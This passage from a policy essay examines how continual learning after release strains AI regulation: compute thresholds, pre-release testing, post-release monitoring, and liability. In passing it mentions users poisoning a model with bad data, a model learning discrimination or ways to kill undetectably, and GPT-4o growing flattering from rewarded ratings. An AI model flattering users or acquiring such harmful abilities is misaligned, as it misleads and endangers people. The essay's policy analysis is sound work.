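Both sets of rules therefore mainly require people to know the range of permitted change and to have evidence that performance stays acceptable. The EU's wording about capacities and limitations comes closest to requiring knowledge of what the system learned. The FDA's approach is stronger in another way, because a maker must name specific changes and the tests for each one. This is a sound basis for confidence in a device like Fibresolve, which has one task and a reliable way to establish the right answer, even if nobody can explain the weights. It's a poorer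 basis when a system could learn something harmful that the planned tests don't measure.

### Why general-purpose models don't fit

A chatbot has no single intended use, so governments need another way to decide which models require close attention. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's law on advanced models, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26. Developers of models above these thresholds must assess serious risks, and in practice they do much of the testing before release.

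Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that learning after release would weaken thresholds based on training compute, because compute would no longer be a good guide to what a model could do. It would also weaken tests done before release, which wouldn't detect abilities the model acquired later in a university laboratory or a pharmaceutical company. If each user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users.

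Counting the extra computation wouldn't solve this. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with seven billion weights uses about 6 × 10^23 operations to learn from 15 trillion tokens. If it then learned from a billion tokens a day, it would add about 4 × 10^19 operations daily and take more than 600 years to reach the EU's threshold, but it could learn a dangerous skill long before then. A million copies learning at the same rate would together exceed the threshold within a day, even though each copy had learned little.

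It's also unclear which of these operations would count. An explanatory passage in the AI Act refers to computation that enhances a model "prior to deployment". SB 53 includes later modifications by the developer, but that may not cover learning that a user triggers.

In a 2026 opinion piece for Mint, the technology lawyer Matthan makes a similar argument about small models. He cites the puzzle results from SEAL, the system that prepares its own updates, but those came from only eight hand-picked puzzles and don't show that small models will soon match large ones. His hospital example is more persuasive. A model that learned continuously from medical work could become very good at identifying treatments that kill undetectably, and tests before release wouldn't reveal this.

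### Monitoring after release

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, by Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that malicious users could make a safe model unsafe by feeding it bad data. The paper proposes monitoring after release as one possible remedy. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act already includes some monitoring of this kind.

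They also describe a change in how developers test models before release. Developers increasingly test what someone with certain resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. To adapt this to continual learning, testers might spend a month teaching a copy of the model, as a determined user would, and then measure what it could do. This would miss much of what millions of users might teach the model, so monitoring would still be needed.

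Wilf-Townsend writes that after a model's release, regulators could require continuous monitoring, examine individual users' copies, or restrict how developers allow their models to change. Monitoring each copy could seriously invade people's privacy, since a model that has learned from someone's work may contain traces of it. Restricting the learning method would avoid this, but developers may not know how to permit useful changes while preventing harmful ones.

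Some policy researchers want to regulate the companies that develop AI instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning would weaken this approach too, because important changes would happen after a model had left its developer's control. The problem would be smaller if the company still ran every copy on its own servers, where it could keep records and stop the learning.

### Who should pay for the harm?

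Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that successfully trains a model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent who uses it for months unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may not have known that the model was changing, and the developer, which understands the technology much better, didn't control what the model learned from the agent.

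Matthan would hold the insurer or its agent responsible. He compares a model developer to an electricity company, whose liability ended at the customer's meter, so it was not liable for a fire started by bad wiring inside the house. Developers would first have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. After that, whoever deployed the model would face strict liability, which means paying for the harm however careful they had been.

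This would give deployers a strong reason to test their models, buy insurance or choose frozen models. But the comparison with electricity is weak in an important respect, because a model's developer designs how it learns, while a power company doesn't design its customers' wiring. OpenAI's users supplied the thumbs-up ratings that probably helped make GPT-4o flattering, but OpenAI had decided to reward the model for them. Matthan's first condition is also hard to meet, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model's safeguards will survive later training.

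Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. According to an explanatory passage, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This gives manufacturers a reason to limit what their products can learn, but an injured person may struggle to prove which version caused the harm if nobody kept a copy.

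### Should governments wait?

The case for waiting is that sensible rules depend on facts nobody has yet. Wilf-Townsend, who doesn't recommend waiting, lists several of them, including whether learning models will run on the developer's servers or on people's own computers, and whether users will be able to add dangerous abilities by accident. A government could require a company to monitor all the models on its servers, but that rule would be nearly useless for models on private laptops. Continual learning might also turn out to be little more than a better memory, or never work well enough for general-purpose products.

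Wilf-Townsend counters that recent experience makes it unwise to assume a technology will never be good enough to matter. The FDA's experience also suggests that rules take a long time to write. More than five years passed between its discussion paper and its first final guidance, which covered much narrower systems and still left automatic updates to case-by-case discussion.

Governments could introduce requirements that would be useful whatever form the technology takes, and decide later who should monitor learning models and how. They could require companies to record which version of a model produced each answer, keep the version they tested and be able to restore it. The FDA already asks device makers about version information and their plans for restoring earlier versions. Storage could be expensive for a model with separate weights for each user, but a company could save only the changes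 from a shared starting point.
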